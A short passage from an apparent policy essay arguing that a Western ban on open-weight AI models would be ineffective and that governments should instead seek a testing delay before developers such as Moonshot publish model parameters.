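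An American or British ban also wouldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, the models that matter most at present, or stop criminals from downloading them. It would mainly restrict domestic developers and law-abiding users, including defenders.

A delay for testing seems easier to defend than a ban. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July, and the British and American institutes produced their preliminary assessment in between. Governments could ask for a longer interval and make publication depend on the results. Eleven days is long enough to compare a model with its rivals, but barely long enough to warn the operators of exposed equipment, and too short for them to act on the warning.

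Such an arrangement would need China's agreement to have much effect. Moonshot's decision to restrict Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least a sign that a Chinese developer sees some reason for restraint. AISI's results are a good reason for outsiders to test such restrictions before the developer releases the model's parameters, while it can still change the model.
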